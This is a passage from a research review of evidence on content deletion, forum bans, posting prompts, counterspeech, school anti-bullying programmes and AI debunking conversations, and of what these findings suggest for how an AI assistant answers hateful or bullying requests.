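Unlike people who reply to a hateful post, platforms can remove it or stop it from appearing. They delete comments, close whole forums and sometimes ask people to reconsider before posting. Deletions and forum bans are the closest evidence on an assistant's refusals, because they withhold content or remove the place where people share it, and prompts to reconsider are the closest evidence on redirection. Both comparisons are loose, which limits what an assistant's developers can learn from them.

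### Deleting hostile comments

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, directly compared deletion with counterspeech. They built a German-language forum and paid 180 people three euros each to comment on nine pictures about feminism, gay and transgender rights, refugees or poverty. Each person saw a thread of earlier comments above the comment box. The researchers had collected these comments and arranged them in one of four ways. Three raters who didn't know which thread the writer had seen then scored every new comment from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile).

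| Thread shown | Average hostility, against the mixed thread | New comments scoring 7 or more | People who wrote any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: two friendly, two neutral, two hostile | – | 24 (5.9%) | 11 of 47 |
| Hostile comments deleted | 0.39 lower | 4 (1.0%) | 3 of 46 |
| Everything but friendly comments deleted | 0.40 lower | 15 (4.1%) | 8 of 42 |
| Hostile comments kept, with critical replies | 0.14 lower (not significant) | 18 (4.4%) | 11 of 45 |

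The critical replies were short rebukes such as "this is a prejudiced judgment". Deleting the hostile comments clearly worked better than leaving them alone, but it is less certain that it worked better than replying. The average scores for deletion and replying differ by only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small, though far fewer people wrote something openly hostile after deletion. The friendly-only thread should have worked at least as well as simple deletion, but it did worse on openly hostile comments. One person wrote seven of the 15 such comments in that thread, so this result probably means little.

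The researchers conclude that people are influenced more by what others do than by seeing someone reprimanded. The experiment didn't test refusal, so it doesn't show that refusal works better than counterspeech. Participants saw threads from which other people's comments had been removed without notice, and nobody deleted or answered the participants' own comments. The finding is therefore about bystanders. If a refusal keeps a cruel comment off Maya's photo, classmates who would have read it may be less likely to add their own.

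Larger trials cast some doubt even on this. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two experiments, each with 100,000 people, on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network whose members use their real names. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments that members had reported and its software rated likely to break the rules, and this cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither experiment significantly changed how many offensive posts or comments people wrote.

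One likely reason is that there was little to hide. In the first trial, less than 1% of the comments that members viewed had been reported as hurtful, whereas a third of the mixed thread in the German forum was hostile. The trials are also less decisive than their size suggests. Members in the first trial posted roughly one offensive comment per 80 people in a month. The smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect was 0.02 SD, which for behaviour this rare is more than half of all the offensive comments, so they could easily have missed a fall of a quarter.

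Nextdoor also hid content without telling its authors. Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West. When Facebook removed a comment and notified the author, the author became less likely to post similar comments. When it only hid the comment, the author's later commenting didn't change significantly. This modestly supports an assistant saying openly that it is declining, since partial compliance is closer to silent hiding. But Facebook's removals always came with a notice, so the effect may have come from the removal rather than the notice.

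Controlled studies of this kind are scarce. For *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* (2022), Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues looked for studies from 1990 to 2020 that tested an online measure against a comparison group and recorded how much hateful content people created or consumed. From 41,177 references, they found two eligible studies, the German forum experiment and a test of a social media campaign in Indonesia. They left out six more because the reports lacked the necessary figures. The pooled result also doesn't include the experiments by Munger and by Siegel and Badaan, which the reviewers mention as examples of what they had in mind.

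Pooling the two studies gave a reduction of 0.13 SD, and the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient. The review prints a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of −0.321 to −0.054. Such intervals are normally symmetrical around the estimate, so the upper end is almost certainly a misprint for +0.054. The corrected range includes zero, so the evidence may be weaker than it appears from the printed interval. Researchers have since run much bigger trials, but on platforms rather than assistants.

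### Closing whole forums

In 2015 Reddit, a site of user-run forums, closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which was devoted to racism against Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, followed 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in the first forum and 3,347 who had done so in the second. They matched each person with a user of similar forums that stayed open, and counted hateful words typical of the two banned forums.

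After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users in the comparison group. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Among those who stayed, the excess of hateful words over the comparison group shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. Many of them moved to other forums on the site, but hateful language there did not rise significantly among either the newcomers or the existing users. Members also set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they soon died out.

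The well-known falls of 91% and 81% exaggerate how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the count included what people had written inside the banned forums. Someone who used slurs only in r/CoonTown would have seemed to reform completely when Reddit closed it, even if his behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. The word lists also came from the banned forums, so part of the measured fall would have been local slang disappearing.

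Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided the problem by studying a later ban and counting only comments made elsewhere on Reddit. In June 2020 the site closed about 2,000 forums but let their users stay. Those users then wrote about 20% fewer slurs in other forums. The drop also appeared when the researchers compared them with other people in the same discussions, so moving to politer discussions doesn't fully explain it. The most active members of the banned forums commented 10% more on the rest of the site than before the ban.

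The 20% fall is a much better guide to how far a ban changes people's behaviour. That is still impressive, since nobody argued with these users or appealed to their sympathy, but it covers only what they did on Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concede that Reddit had in a sense made these people "someone else's problem". Both banned groups had regrouped on Voat, a rival site, where the researchers found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate.

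### Where people go instead

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum of self-described involuntary celibates with strongly anti-feminist views. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Organisers of both communities set up the new websites and urged everyone to move. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

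Their counts allow a rough estimate of how many posters moved to the replacement sites. About 80,000 accounts had posted in r/The_Donald, and 8,651 of those usernames (11%) reappeared on the new site. Others presumably came back under new names. The new site had 38,510 active accounts, so at most 48% of the original posters can have followed, even if each account belonged to a different former member. For r/Incels, the same calculation gives between 2% and 13%. Most people who had posted in these forums didn't go on posting at the replacement, although some may have gone somewhere else.

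Posting held up much better than the number of people. Daily posts dropped at the move by 55% of their earlier average for the Trump forum and by 73% for Incels. But over the full 120 days, the raw totals were only about 10% lower for the Trump forum and 15% higher for Incels, which had been growing quickly before the ban. The people who moved had been unusually heavy posters on Reddit. They mostly posted less after moving, but there were still enough of them to keep the new sites active.

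Among Trump forum posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic also rose after the move, by 0.9 percentage points (a 42% increase), and then slowly declined. The researchers found no significant change in toxicity for Incels. The Trump community had fewer people and nearly as many posts after it moved, but a higher share of those posts were toxic, so it is unclear whether it produced more or less abuse in total.

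These figures probably understate how often people find another way to get the text after an assistant refuses. When a forum is banned, its members lose thousands of readers, whom no member can replace alone. Someone who asks an assistant for an insult loses only the text, which is far easier to replace. The estimate for bans may be more accurate for requests that take real effort to fulfil, but nobody has measured this. However, the two communities were unusual in having organisers who prepared a new site, and a lone requester has no such help.

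The rise in toxicity is less of a worry with assistants, because it happened in a community whose most committed members had gathered on their own site, with few outsiders to object. A refusal doesn't bring people together, and unlike a ban, it doesn't punish a whole group for months of earlier posts. It also leaves the requester in a conversation where the assistant can still offer something else.

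### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter tried a gentler measure in early 2021. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports an experiment with 219,052 people who had drafted an offensive reply to another user. All three researchers worked for Twitter or had done so during the research. Half of the participants saw a message before their reply went out. It showed them the draft, asked whether they wanted to review it, and let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway.

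People posted 69% of these drafts unchanged, deleted 9% and revised 22%. The researchers examined 100 edited replies and found that 37 were milder, 60 were just as offensive and three were worse. In 18 cases the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. About 17 prompts in 100 led to a deleted or milder reply.

The prompt also seemed to influence what people did next. Over the six weeks of the experiment, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group drafted a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer drafted a fifth. (The paper's discussion puts the last figure at 20%, which doesn't match its table.) The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies. They did not send fewer replies overall, so lower activity doesn't explain the drop, as it might in the studies by Hangartner and colleagues and Jahani and colleagues, where people posted less of everything. By a rough calculation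 from the paper's numbers, about three quarters of the reduction came from how people responded to the prompts, and the rest came from offensive replies that people no longer drafted.

Evasion could also explain the later effect. The researchers counted offensive replies with the same software that triggered the prompts, so anyone who learned to word insults in a way the software missed would have seemed less offensive. The edits with asterisks show that some people were already trying to disguise their insults. An assistant's developers would face the same problem if they judged success by whether their own filter caught fewer hateful requests.

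The effect also weakened with repetition. People deleted 11% of drafts at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Even those who went on to draft five or more offensive replies reacted to their first prompt much as everyone else did.

This prompt is a useful test of what a pause alone can do, because Twitter did not block the post or suggest other wording. More than two thirds of the time, people who had just written an insult looked at it again and sent it, which is evidence against the view that most abuse is a momentary lapse. However, they had already put in the effort of writing the insult, which someone asking an AI assistant to write one has not.

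### Offering other words

Twitter left its users to find better wording themselves, but Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested software that suggested it, in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*. In October 2022 they put 1,574 Americans into online chats about gun laws, each with someone who disagreed. In half of the conditions, one person in the pair got help from GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. At every other turn, the software offered three rewordings of that person's message before it was sent. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged it as a legitimate view and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit it or keep the original.

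Writers accepted a rewording 1,798 times, or two thirds of the time, according to the paper. (Elsewhere it gives the number of replaced messages as 899, exactly half that number, so the true rate may be lower.) The suggestions mainly benefited the writers' conversation partners. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points better than the control group did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' views in general. The writers did not enjoy the conversation more, although they too became somewhat more respectful of opponents. Opinions on guns changed no more than in the control group. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted people again nearly three months later.

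We shouldn't expect two thirds of hostile requesters to accept a courteous alternative. GPT-3 offered its suggestions whatever the tone of the message, and most people who join a paid study to discuss gun laws with a stranger presumably don't intend to hurt anyone. Those who accepted a suggestion were already happy to be polite and were choosing a more tactful way to make their point.

The rewordings also kept the writer's position intact, as the researchers intended. That is fine for an argument about gun laws but not for hateful content. "Immigrants are too lazy to hold down a job" is still hateful when an assistant rewrites it as a measured concern about work ethic, and the measured version is easier to publish and harder for a platform to detect. Offering a politer wording makes sense only when the abusive message contains a legitimate point. For most hateful requests, the assistant would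 have to redirect the user to other information or another subject.

Three more recent works come closer to the problem, but none tests what happens when someone sets out to be abusive and an AI offers them different words. In the laboratory experiment in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026), people drafted comments on political posts, and before AI characters replied, some were prompted to consider how to show more intellectual humility. *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, a registered trial, randomly assigns people when they send their first toxic message and tracks how toxic they are afterwards. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that AI suggest kinder wording, but warns that such tools could misread a message's tone or annoy people.

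### A message to a classmate

Suppose a student tells an assistant that her classmate Leo has passed round a photo of her crying. She wants a message so cruel that he won't dare come to school tomorrow. The assistant might answer, "I won't write something to scare him out of school. But he had no right to share that photo, and you could tell him, 'You sent round a photo of me without asking. Delete it today and tell the others to delete it. If it's still going round tomorrow, I'm showing Mr Shah.'"

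This message is firm but contains no insult. It describes what Leo did, makes a demand and explains what will follow. It also helps the student more than the cruel version would, because frightening Leo wouldn't get the photo deleted.

Some of the evidence supports this answer. Katsaros and colleagues showed that a minority of people about to send an insult will drop or soften it if something interrupts them. Argyle and colleagues showed that people often use wording an AI has written for them, and that the recipients are better off. The second finding only partly applies here, because those recipients got courteous messages that acknowledged their views, and Leo would be getting an ultimatum. He might well react badly, though surely no worse than to the cruel message.

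No one has tested whether the student would send the firm message instead of getting the cruel one some other way. The Twitter users wanted to send something abusive, but nobody offered them an alternative. The people in the gun debates were offered one, but most of them had probably not wanted to be abusive. It is also unknown whether a refusal with an alternative prevents more cruel messages than a refusal alone, since the student could send both messages. A trial could settle this by randomly giving similar requesters a refusal with or without an alternative and finding out what they sent.

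Until someone runs such a study, the case for offering the alternative is mostly that it has little downside. If the student ignores it, the assistant still hasn't written the cruel message, and she is no worse off than after a plain refusal. But this works only because she has a real grievance. The pupil who wants the whole class to avoid Maya has no complaint against her for the assistant to reword.

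## Bystanders who speak up: laboratory and school studies

If a cruel comment does appear under Maya's photo, most of the classmates who see it will probably say nothing. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. Psychologists have long studied why so few people speak up and what happens when someone does. Some experiments measure how people react when someone objects to a biased remark they have just made, which is roughly the requester's position. Others measure how the objection affects other people who hear it, which matters only when an assistant's answer has an audience.

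### From noticing to acting

In the 1960s the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies, such as smoke seeping into a room, and watched who did something about them. They concluded that a witness goes through five steps before acting, and that anyone who fails at one of them does nothing. One of Maya's classmates would have to:

1. notice the comment
2. interpret it as cruelty rather than a joke
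3. feel responsible for doing something
4. feel able to do it
5. decide that speaking up is worth the cost

*The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate* (Cypris, 2024), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, describes what makes bystanders less likely to speak up online. People miss coded insults, such as triple brackets around a word that stands for Jews. They can't always tell whether "bitch" is abuse or banter between friends. A large audience weakens the sense of responsibility, because everyone can leave it to someone else to reply. In an experiment Cypris cites, people were more willing to answer an anti-immigrant post if four other users had seen it than if 4,000 had. Anyone who replies also leaves a permanent record that the person who wrote the post and his friends can find.

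Most of these obstacles don't exist for an assistant. It receives the request directly, there is no crowd to leave the job to, and nobody can take revenge on it. The only remaining obstacle is interpretation, since the assistant may be unable to tell a bully from a friend preparing a joke that Maya would enjoy. The model therefore explains little about what an assistant does.

An assistant is also not quite a bystander, because the requester asks it before the act, the target is absent, and it can decline to take part. Researchers who study bullying distinguish between pupils who help the bully, those who cheer, those who stay out of it and those who defend the victim. An assistant that refuses to write the comment has stayed out of it, which is better than helping but does not defend Maya.

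The model may be more useful for understanding the requester, who is sometimes a bystander himself. For example, a pupil who has watched three others mock Maya's skin may ask an assistant for an insult to add. He has noticed the mockery but may have taken it for a joke, and the assistant's answer would reach him while he is still deciding whether to join in.

### Confronting the person who made the remark

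Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark tested direct confrontation in *Standing Up for a Change* (2006). Participants looked at photographs with short descriptions and guessed something about each person. Some items invited a stereotyped answer. For example, a photograph of a Black man might come with the statement that he can be found behind bars, and participants could answer "criminal" or, with more thought, "bartender". After participants had given stereotyped answers, a partner in the task objected. The researchers then counted the stereotyped answers participants gave to further items.

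Participants gave fewer stereotypical answers about Black people after a partner objected to their earlier ones, whether the objection was mild or hostile and whether the partner was Black or white. In a third experiment, they also reported less prejudiced attitudes. But they were annoyed with the partner and rated the partner less favourably, especially after a hostile objection. They were also annoyed with themselves, and the researchers think this guilt made them more careful.

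The finding matters for assistants because people changed after just one person objected to what they had said. It also complicates the idea of reactance, since people can resent a rebuke and still act on it. A developer who judged an assistant's answers only by how much users liked them would have scored these confrontations as failures.

There are three reasons to expect an assistant's objection to have less effect. First, the researchers designed the task to make participants stereotype without meaning to, and many would have been embarrassed to discover that they had, whereas someone who asks for an ethnic joke about a classmate knows what he is asking for. Second, the participants couldn't swap their partner for a more agreeable one, but a requester who dislikes an assistant can open another. An assistant therefore has more to lose by being hostile, and no reason to be, since the mild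 objection worked too. Third, participants answered the further items soon after the objection, so the drop in stereotyping shows that they were on their guard, not that they had changed permanently.

Hearing someone else take a stand can also change what people say, even if they have done nothing wrong themselves. In *Reducing the Expression of Racial Prejudice* (1991), Fletcher Blanchard and colleagues had an interviewer ask students on an American campus for their views on racism at the college. Another student, secretly working with the researchers, answered first and either condemned racism or excused it. Students who heard racism condemned expressed more strongly antiracist opinions than those who heard it excused. Blanchard and colleagues found the same kind of influence in *Condemning and Condoning Racism* (1994).

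This influence works in both directions, so an assistant that agrees with a bigoted claim could do some harm beyond the text it produces. But the person who spoke first seemed to be a fellow student, so an assistant may not have the same influence.

### What onlookers do next

Counterspeakers often hope that others will follow their example. Cypris tested this over two weeks with 856 German adults, who visited a mock social media forum up to five times. On each visit they saw sixteen news headlines, four of which had hateful comments beneath them. For half the participants, other users had rebuked three of the four hateful comments. The other half saw only neutral replies or none. Cypris then checked whether participants wrote their own rebuke under a hateful comment that nobody had challenged. After each visit, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the forum's users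 speak out against hate speech.

| Visit | Wrote a rebuke: neutral group | Wrote a rebuke: counterspeech group | Belief that users speak out: neutral group | Belief that users speak out: counterspeech group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 17.1% | 3.09 | 4.37 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 18.1% | 2.95 | 4.80 |
| 4 (no counterspeech shown) | 20.6% | 26.5% | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| 5 (no counterspeech shown) | 17.5% | 25.3% | 3.31 | 3.76 |

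Across all five visits, people in the counterspeech group wrote a rebuke about 20% of the time, compared with about 15% in the neutral group (p = 0.014). The counterspeech group was still writing rebukes more often six days after last seeing anyone else speak up. At these rates, a hateful comment read by ten people would draw an average of two rebukes instead of 1.5.

Cypris attributes about half of the effect to norms, meaning that people spoke up because they had learned that users of this forum do. The visit-by-visit figures fit this explanation badly. The two groups' beliefs about the forum differed most on the second and third visits, when their behaviour was nearly the same. On the last two visits, their beliefs were much closer, but their behaviour again differed widely. Chance could have produced this pattern, since the gap at any single visit is estimated imprecisely. Alternatively,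 seeing others deal with hateful comments may both encourage people and make them feel less needed, with the second effect stopping once the others fall silent.

A further 17% of the effect seems to come from how serious people thought hate speech was. Participants rated a hypothetical comment outside the forum, and the two groups differed by at most about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is small but useful to know about, because reminding someone that a remark does harm may not require a crowd.

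In *Tackling hate speech online*, Jia and Schumann (2025) found much less. They recruited 250 adults in the UK and analysed answers from 246. Everyone read a short Twitter thread in which one user replied to another with anti-Chinese abuse. In four of the five groups, a third user then explained to the abuser why he was wrong, called on others to intervene, changed the subject or insulted him. In the fifth group, no third user replied. Participants then rated how likely they were to do each of eight things, such as reporting the abuse, comforting the victim, sharing the abusive tweet or scrolling past.

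Explaining, calling for help and insulting had no significant effect on any of the responses they were supposed to influence. Changing the subject had the unwelcome effect of making people more inclined to ignore the abuse (4.16 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 in the group that saw no reply; 0.56 SD, p = 0.007). Jia and Schumann suggest that a witness who changes the subject makes the abuse look too trivial to bother with. This result is shaky, because a broader test comparing all five groups fell just short of significance after correction.

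The two studies conflict less than they seem to. With about 50 people in each group, Jia and Schumann could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.57 SD, and the difference at the first visit to Cypris's forum was about 0.2 SD. Jia and Schumann also asked participants what they would do. When Cypris asked the same question about a hypothetical comment, she found no effect on the answers (p = 0.72), even though the same people's behaviour had changed. About half of Jia and Schumann's participants were of Chinese origin, so the abuse was aimed at their own group. Those participants were closer to targets than bystanders, and may have had settled habits for dealing with such abuse.

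In another of Cypris's experiments, 866 students and retired people saw a hateful comment about Czechs or Faroe Islanders, followed by either a rebuke or a neutral reply. Those who saw the rebuke were more likely to speak up against a second hateful comment about the other group. Overall, the effect did not depend on whether the rebuke came from someone of their own generation. In two earlier experiments, students tended to assume that whoever opposed the hate was one of them, even when the profile didn't indicate this. This might help an anonymous human counterspeaker, but people seem unlikely to make the same assumption about software.

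Cypris also ran a field experiment, much like Munger's, with 481 white users of X who had insulted someone with a slur for Black people, and the results were less encouraging. None of the accounts that rebuked them led more onlookers to object. Onlookers sided with the abuser in 9.2% of exchanges when nobody had rebuked him, 1.1% when a white account with over 400 followers had, and 13.4% when an equally popular account of a person of colour had. Each group had fewer than a hundred exchanges, so the 1.1% represents about one exchange and the true gap may be much smaller. For the typical abuser, though, only a rebuke from the popular account of a person of colour reduced later use of the slur, the reverse of what Munger found among heavier offenders.

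### When a bot speaks up

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how onlookers respond to a chatbot that answers hate speech. They built Civilbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write its replies, and put it on a copy of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a label identified it as the platform's own. The 52 participants were aged 18 to 27 and were interested in sensitive topics but usually kept quiet about them. Each read eight hateful posts, each with a different kind of reply from Civilbot. A reply was either a question or a statement, had a friendly or sharp tone, and appealed either to reason (by giving facts or exposing a contradiction) or to feeling (by condemning the post's author or supporting the target).

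Participants found the bot moderately credible (3.3 out of 5) but rated the strength of its reasons lower (2.8). They rated replies that appealed to reason as better and more acceptable than replies that appealed to feeling, especially when the tone was friendly. Their confidence about answering hate speech and their willingness to take part both rose slightly after they saw the bot's replies, but the bot's strategy made no significant difference to either. Since the study had no comparison group without a bot, the rise might have come just from spending time thinking about the post.

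In interviews, participants described reactions that would largely cancel out in an average, which explains why the average changed so little. Some built on the bot's reply by thinking of examples to add. Others were relieved that they no longer had to answer and were content to press "like". When the bot argued badly, some concluded that the task must be too hard for them too, while others felt compelled to correct it. These reactions also mean that a bot that answers every hateful post might leave fewer people answering. Several participants wanted it to reply only to posts that were attracting attention.

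Several participants also disliked hearing a machine attack a human, though they were happy to be harsh in their own comments. Others found declarations such as "I stand with" some group hollow, and one said of the bot that "it's just typing words". This complicates the use of empathy-based replies. People found a bot's claims about its own sympathies absurd, but a bot can still describe what an insult does to someone. One participant said that a reply about nurses' work during the pandemic had changed their view of an attack on nurses. Obermaier and colleagues similarly warn that AI-written counterspeech can seem robotic and may backfire.

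The participants were 52 young people recruited through one messaging app, and other groups may not share their preferences. They already opposed hate speech, so someone making a hateful or harassing request might rate the same replies quite differently.

### Anti-bullying programmes in schools

School trials are much larger, and some measured bullying itself rather than what people say about it. The best known tested KiVa, a Finnish programme built on the idea that bullies are partly performing for their classmates. Pupils get lessons and a computer game about what onlookers can do, and a team of teachers deals with individual cases. Antti Kärnä and colleagues randomly assigned 78 schools, with 8,237 pupils aged 10 to 12, to use the programme or carry on as usual. After nine months, pupils in KiVa schools were less likely to report bullying others or being bullied, and classmates named fewer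 of them as victims. The programme improved seven of the eleven outcomes measured. In a later trial in 118 primary schools in England and Wales, pupils in KiVa schools had about 13% lower odds of reporting that they were bullied. Results among Finnish teenagers were less consistent.

When a case of bullying came to light in the Finnish trial, teachers took the bully aside for a private talk, which is closer to an assistant's situation than anything else in the school research. Claire Garandeau and colleagues, in *Tackling Acute Cases of School Bullying in the KiVa Anti-Bullying Program* (2014), compared two ways of conducting this talk. In half the schools, chosen at random, teachers told the bully plainly that the behaviour was wrong and had to stop. In the other half, they avoided blame, shared their concern for the victim and asked the bully what might improve things. Victims in 78% of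 the 339 cases said the bullying had stopped, and neither approach did better overall. Telling the bully plainly to stop worked better with pupils in grades 7 to 9 and in cases that had begun recently.

This is a rare direct comparison of condemnation and empathy in private, and like the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, it shows no clear advantage for empathy. It is particularly relevant to a pupil of Maya's age, for whom a plain "no, this is bullying" may be at least as good as an appeal to his feelings. But the teachers knew both children, could punish the bully and arranged to meet him again. We also can't attribute the full 78% to the talks, because some cases would have ended anyway and every school in the comparison was running KiVa.

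For *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), Elizabeth Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tested a way to reduce conflict entirely through peers in 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 pupils. They first asked all the pupils whom they spent time with. In a random half of the schools, they invited 20 to 32 randomly chosen pupils to campaign against conflict however they liked. These pupils put up posters and gave wristbands to classmates they had seen doing something friendly. Over the year, the schools with campaigns recorded 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict between pupils than the other schools.

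The effect was stronger in schools where the group included more of the pupils others paid most attention to. Because the group was chosen at random, this is good evidence that the effect depended partly on who delivered the message. But a school is a very different setting from a private chat with an assistant.

HateLess, a German school programme, deals with hate speech rather than bullying in general. *Effects of the Prevention Program “HateLess. Together against Hatred” on Adolescents’ Empathy* (Wachs, Krause and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents in Germany had witnessed hate speech at school in the past year and 19% admitted to using it. Over one school week, pupils learn what hate speech is, watch a film about someone it hurts, act out ways to step in and practise arguing without insults. Wachs and colleagues compared 567 pupils who took part with 253 who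 didn't, all aged 12 to 16 and from 11 schools. A month later, the participants reported more empathy with victims, more confidence that they could intervene and more counterspeech than before, while the other pupils' answers did not change.

The evidence for HateLess is weaker than for KiVa or the New Jersey campaign. It relies entirely on pupils' self-reports, collected shortly after their school had spent a week telling them that good people speak up. With only 11 schools, a local event or one enthusiastic teacher could account for some of the difference. Wachs and colleagues calculate that the programme increased counterspeech partly by raising empathy and confidence. This is plausible, since they cite findings that KiVa raised both, but HateLess changed many things at once and nobody varied empathy separately.

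### Private answers and public ones

Effects that depend on peers, such as those in the New Jersey schools and Cypris's forum, are better documented than effects that don't, but an assistant talking to one person can't reproduce the peer effects.

Being challenged by one person about something one has just said could still have an effect in private. Czopp, Monteith and Mark found this effect between strangers, and the KiVa teachers at least did not need an audience for their talks. A reminder that the words would do real harm might also work without witnesses. But nobody in these studies was challenged by a machine, and both guilt and embarrassment may be weaker when no other person knows what was said. A pupil who wants to could also practise disagreeing with a friend by rehearsing with an assistant, much as pupils do in the HateLess role-plays.

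Some assistants answer in front of an audience. On X, users can call on the assistant Grok in the middle of a public thread, and several messaging apps let people bring an assistant into a group chat. Suppose a pupil writes in the class group, "Give us your best joke about Maya's skin." Twenty-five classmates will see the answer, and Maya may be one of them. The assistant is much closer here to being a bystander in Latané and Darley's sense, so the studies of onlookers apply more directly.

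These studies suggest that the assistant shouldn't just change the subject. "How about a joke about Mondays instead?" is harmless enough in private, but in front of the class it could make the request seem trivial, which is how Jia and Schumann explain their one significant result. A better answer would be "I won't joke about Maya's skin. Eczema isn't catching, and it hurts to be laughed at for it." This is calm and factual, which onlookers preferred in the study by Wang and colleagues, and it makes no claim about the assistant's own feelings. A long or scornful rebuke would embarrass the pupil in front of his friends and might provoke him, as public corrections seemed to do in the debunking experiment on Twitter.

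An assistant can also help someone else speak up. One of Maya's friends might see the request in the group and ask the assistant privately what to write. Obermaier and colleagues think AI could help people compose counterspeech like this, though they caution that many will not bother to use it. The friend has already noticed the problem and feels responsible, but she lacks the fourth step, the sense that she can do something. If she then posts "Leave her alone, it's not funny" in her own name, the class hears the objection from a classmate.

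## Conversations with AI that correct beliefs or build empathy

Most counterspeech is a sentence or two from a stranger, but since 2024 several research teams have tested longer, private conversations between one person and an AI. These are much closer to an assistant's situation than a Twitter thread or a school, although the participants had agreed to a conversation and hadn't asked for anything hateful.

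Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, for example about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and had each chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. With some participants, the model disputed the theory by answering the evidence they had offered for it. With the rest, it discussed a neutral topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the first experiment, belief had not risen again two months later.

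These results surprised people because psychologists had often assumed that conspiracy theories satisfy a need, such as feeling in control, and that facts would therefore make little difference. Hateful claims might still be harder to shift than, say, the belief that the moon landings were faked, which needn't involve disliking anybody. Someone who thinks Jews secretly run the government may think so because he dislikes Jews.

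### Arguing with a belief or labelling it

In January 2025 Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the method on antisemitic beliefs, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They asked 2,432 American adults about six claims, including that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. Half of them, 1,224 people, rated at least one claim as more likely true than false. These people then went through the experiment:

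1. They had already rated how favourably they saw Jews and ten other groups.
2. They looked again at the antisemitic claim they had rated highest, and explained in their own words what they believed and why.
3. GPT-4 Turbo condensed their explanation into one statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
4. They had one of three experiences, chosen at random.
5. They rated the statement and the groups again.

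In the debunking group, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk participants out of their belief. Its instructions were to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts rather than scolding. In the control group, the same model discussed the pros and cons of working from home. The third group also had the chat about working from home, but then read a label-only reply, which said that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

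Debunking lowered confidence by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat (0.64 SD) and by 9.3 points more than the label (0.46 SD). The points are a better guide than the SDs because the experiment admitted only people who already believed one of the claims. Their ratings therefore varied little, which makes any change look large in SDs. Average confidence in the debunking group fell from about 82 to 67, so the typical participant still leaned towards believing the theory.

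Subtracting one difference from the other gives an effect of about 3.8 points for the label. Rabb and colleagues don't report how precise this comparison is, but the precision of the other two suggests that the effect isn't due to chance. The label seems to have helped a little. On average, it didn't make people more resistant, although reactance theory might lead us to expect that.

The label group is the closest we have to a test of a moralising refusal. Suppose someone asks for a post about Jewish bankers secretly running the government, and the assistant answers, "I can't help with that. It's an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and ideas like this are dangerous." Like people in the label group, the requester learns how a machine classifies his belief but gets no reason to doubt it. The comparison suggests that an assistant would do better to explain what is wrong with the claim.

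But a refusal differs from the label in ways that could matter. Participants hadn't asked for a post, so the label denied them nothing and was less likely than a refusal to provoke reactance. The label was also a notice of another AI's conclusion, shown after a friendly chat, whereas a refusal comes from the assistant the person is talking to. Rabb and colleagues measured only beliefs and feelings, so their study can't show whether people who get a lecture are more likely to look for the content elsewhere.

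The comparison between debunking and labelling is also imperfect, because people in the debunking group spent a whole conversation on their belief while people in the label group read a short message about it. Some of the 9.3 points may therefore come from the extra time and attention rather than from the facts. People may also feel more obliged to concede something after arguing with a chatbot for several minutes than after reading a notice.

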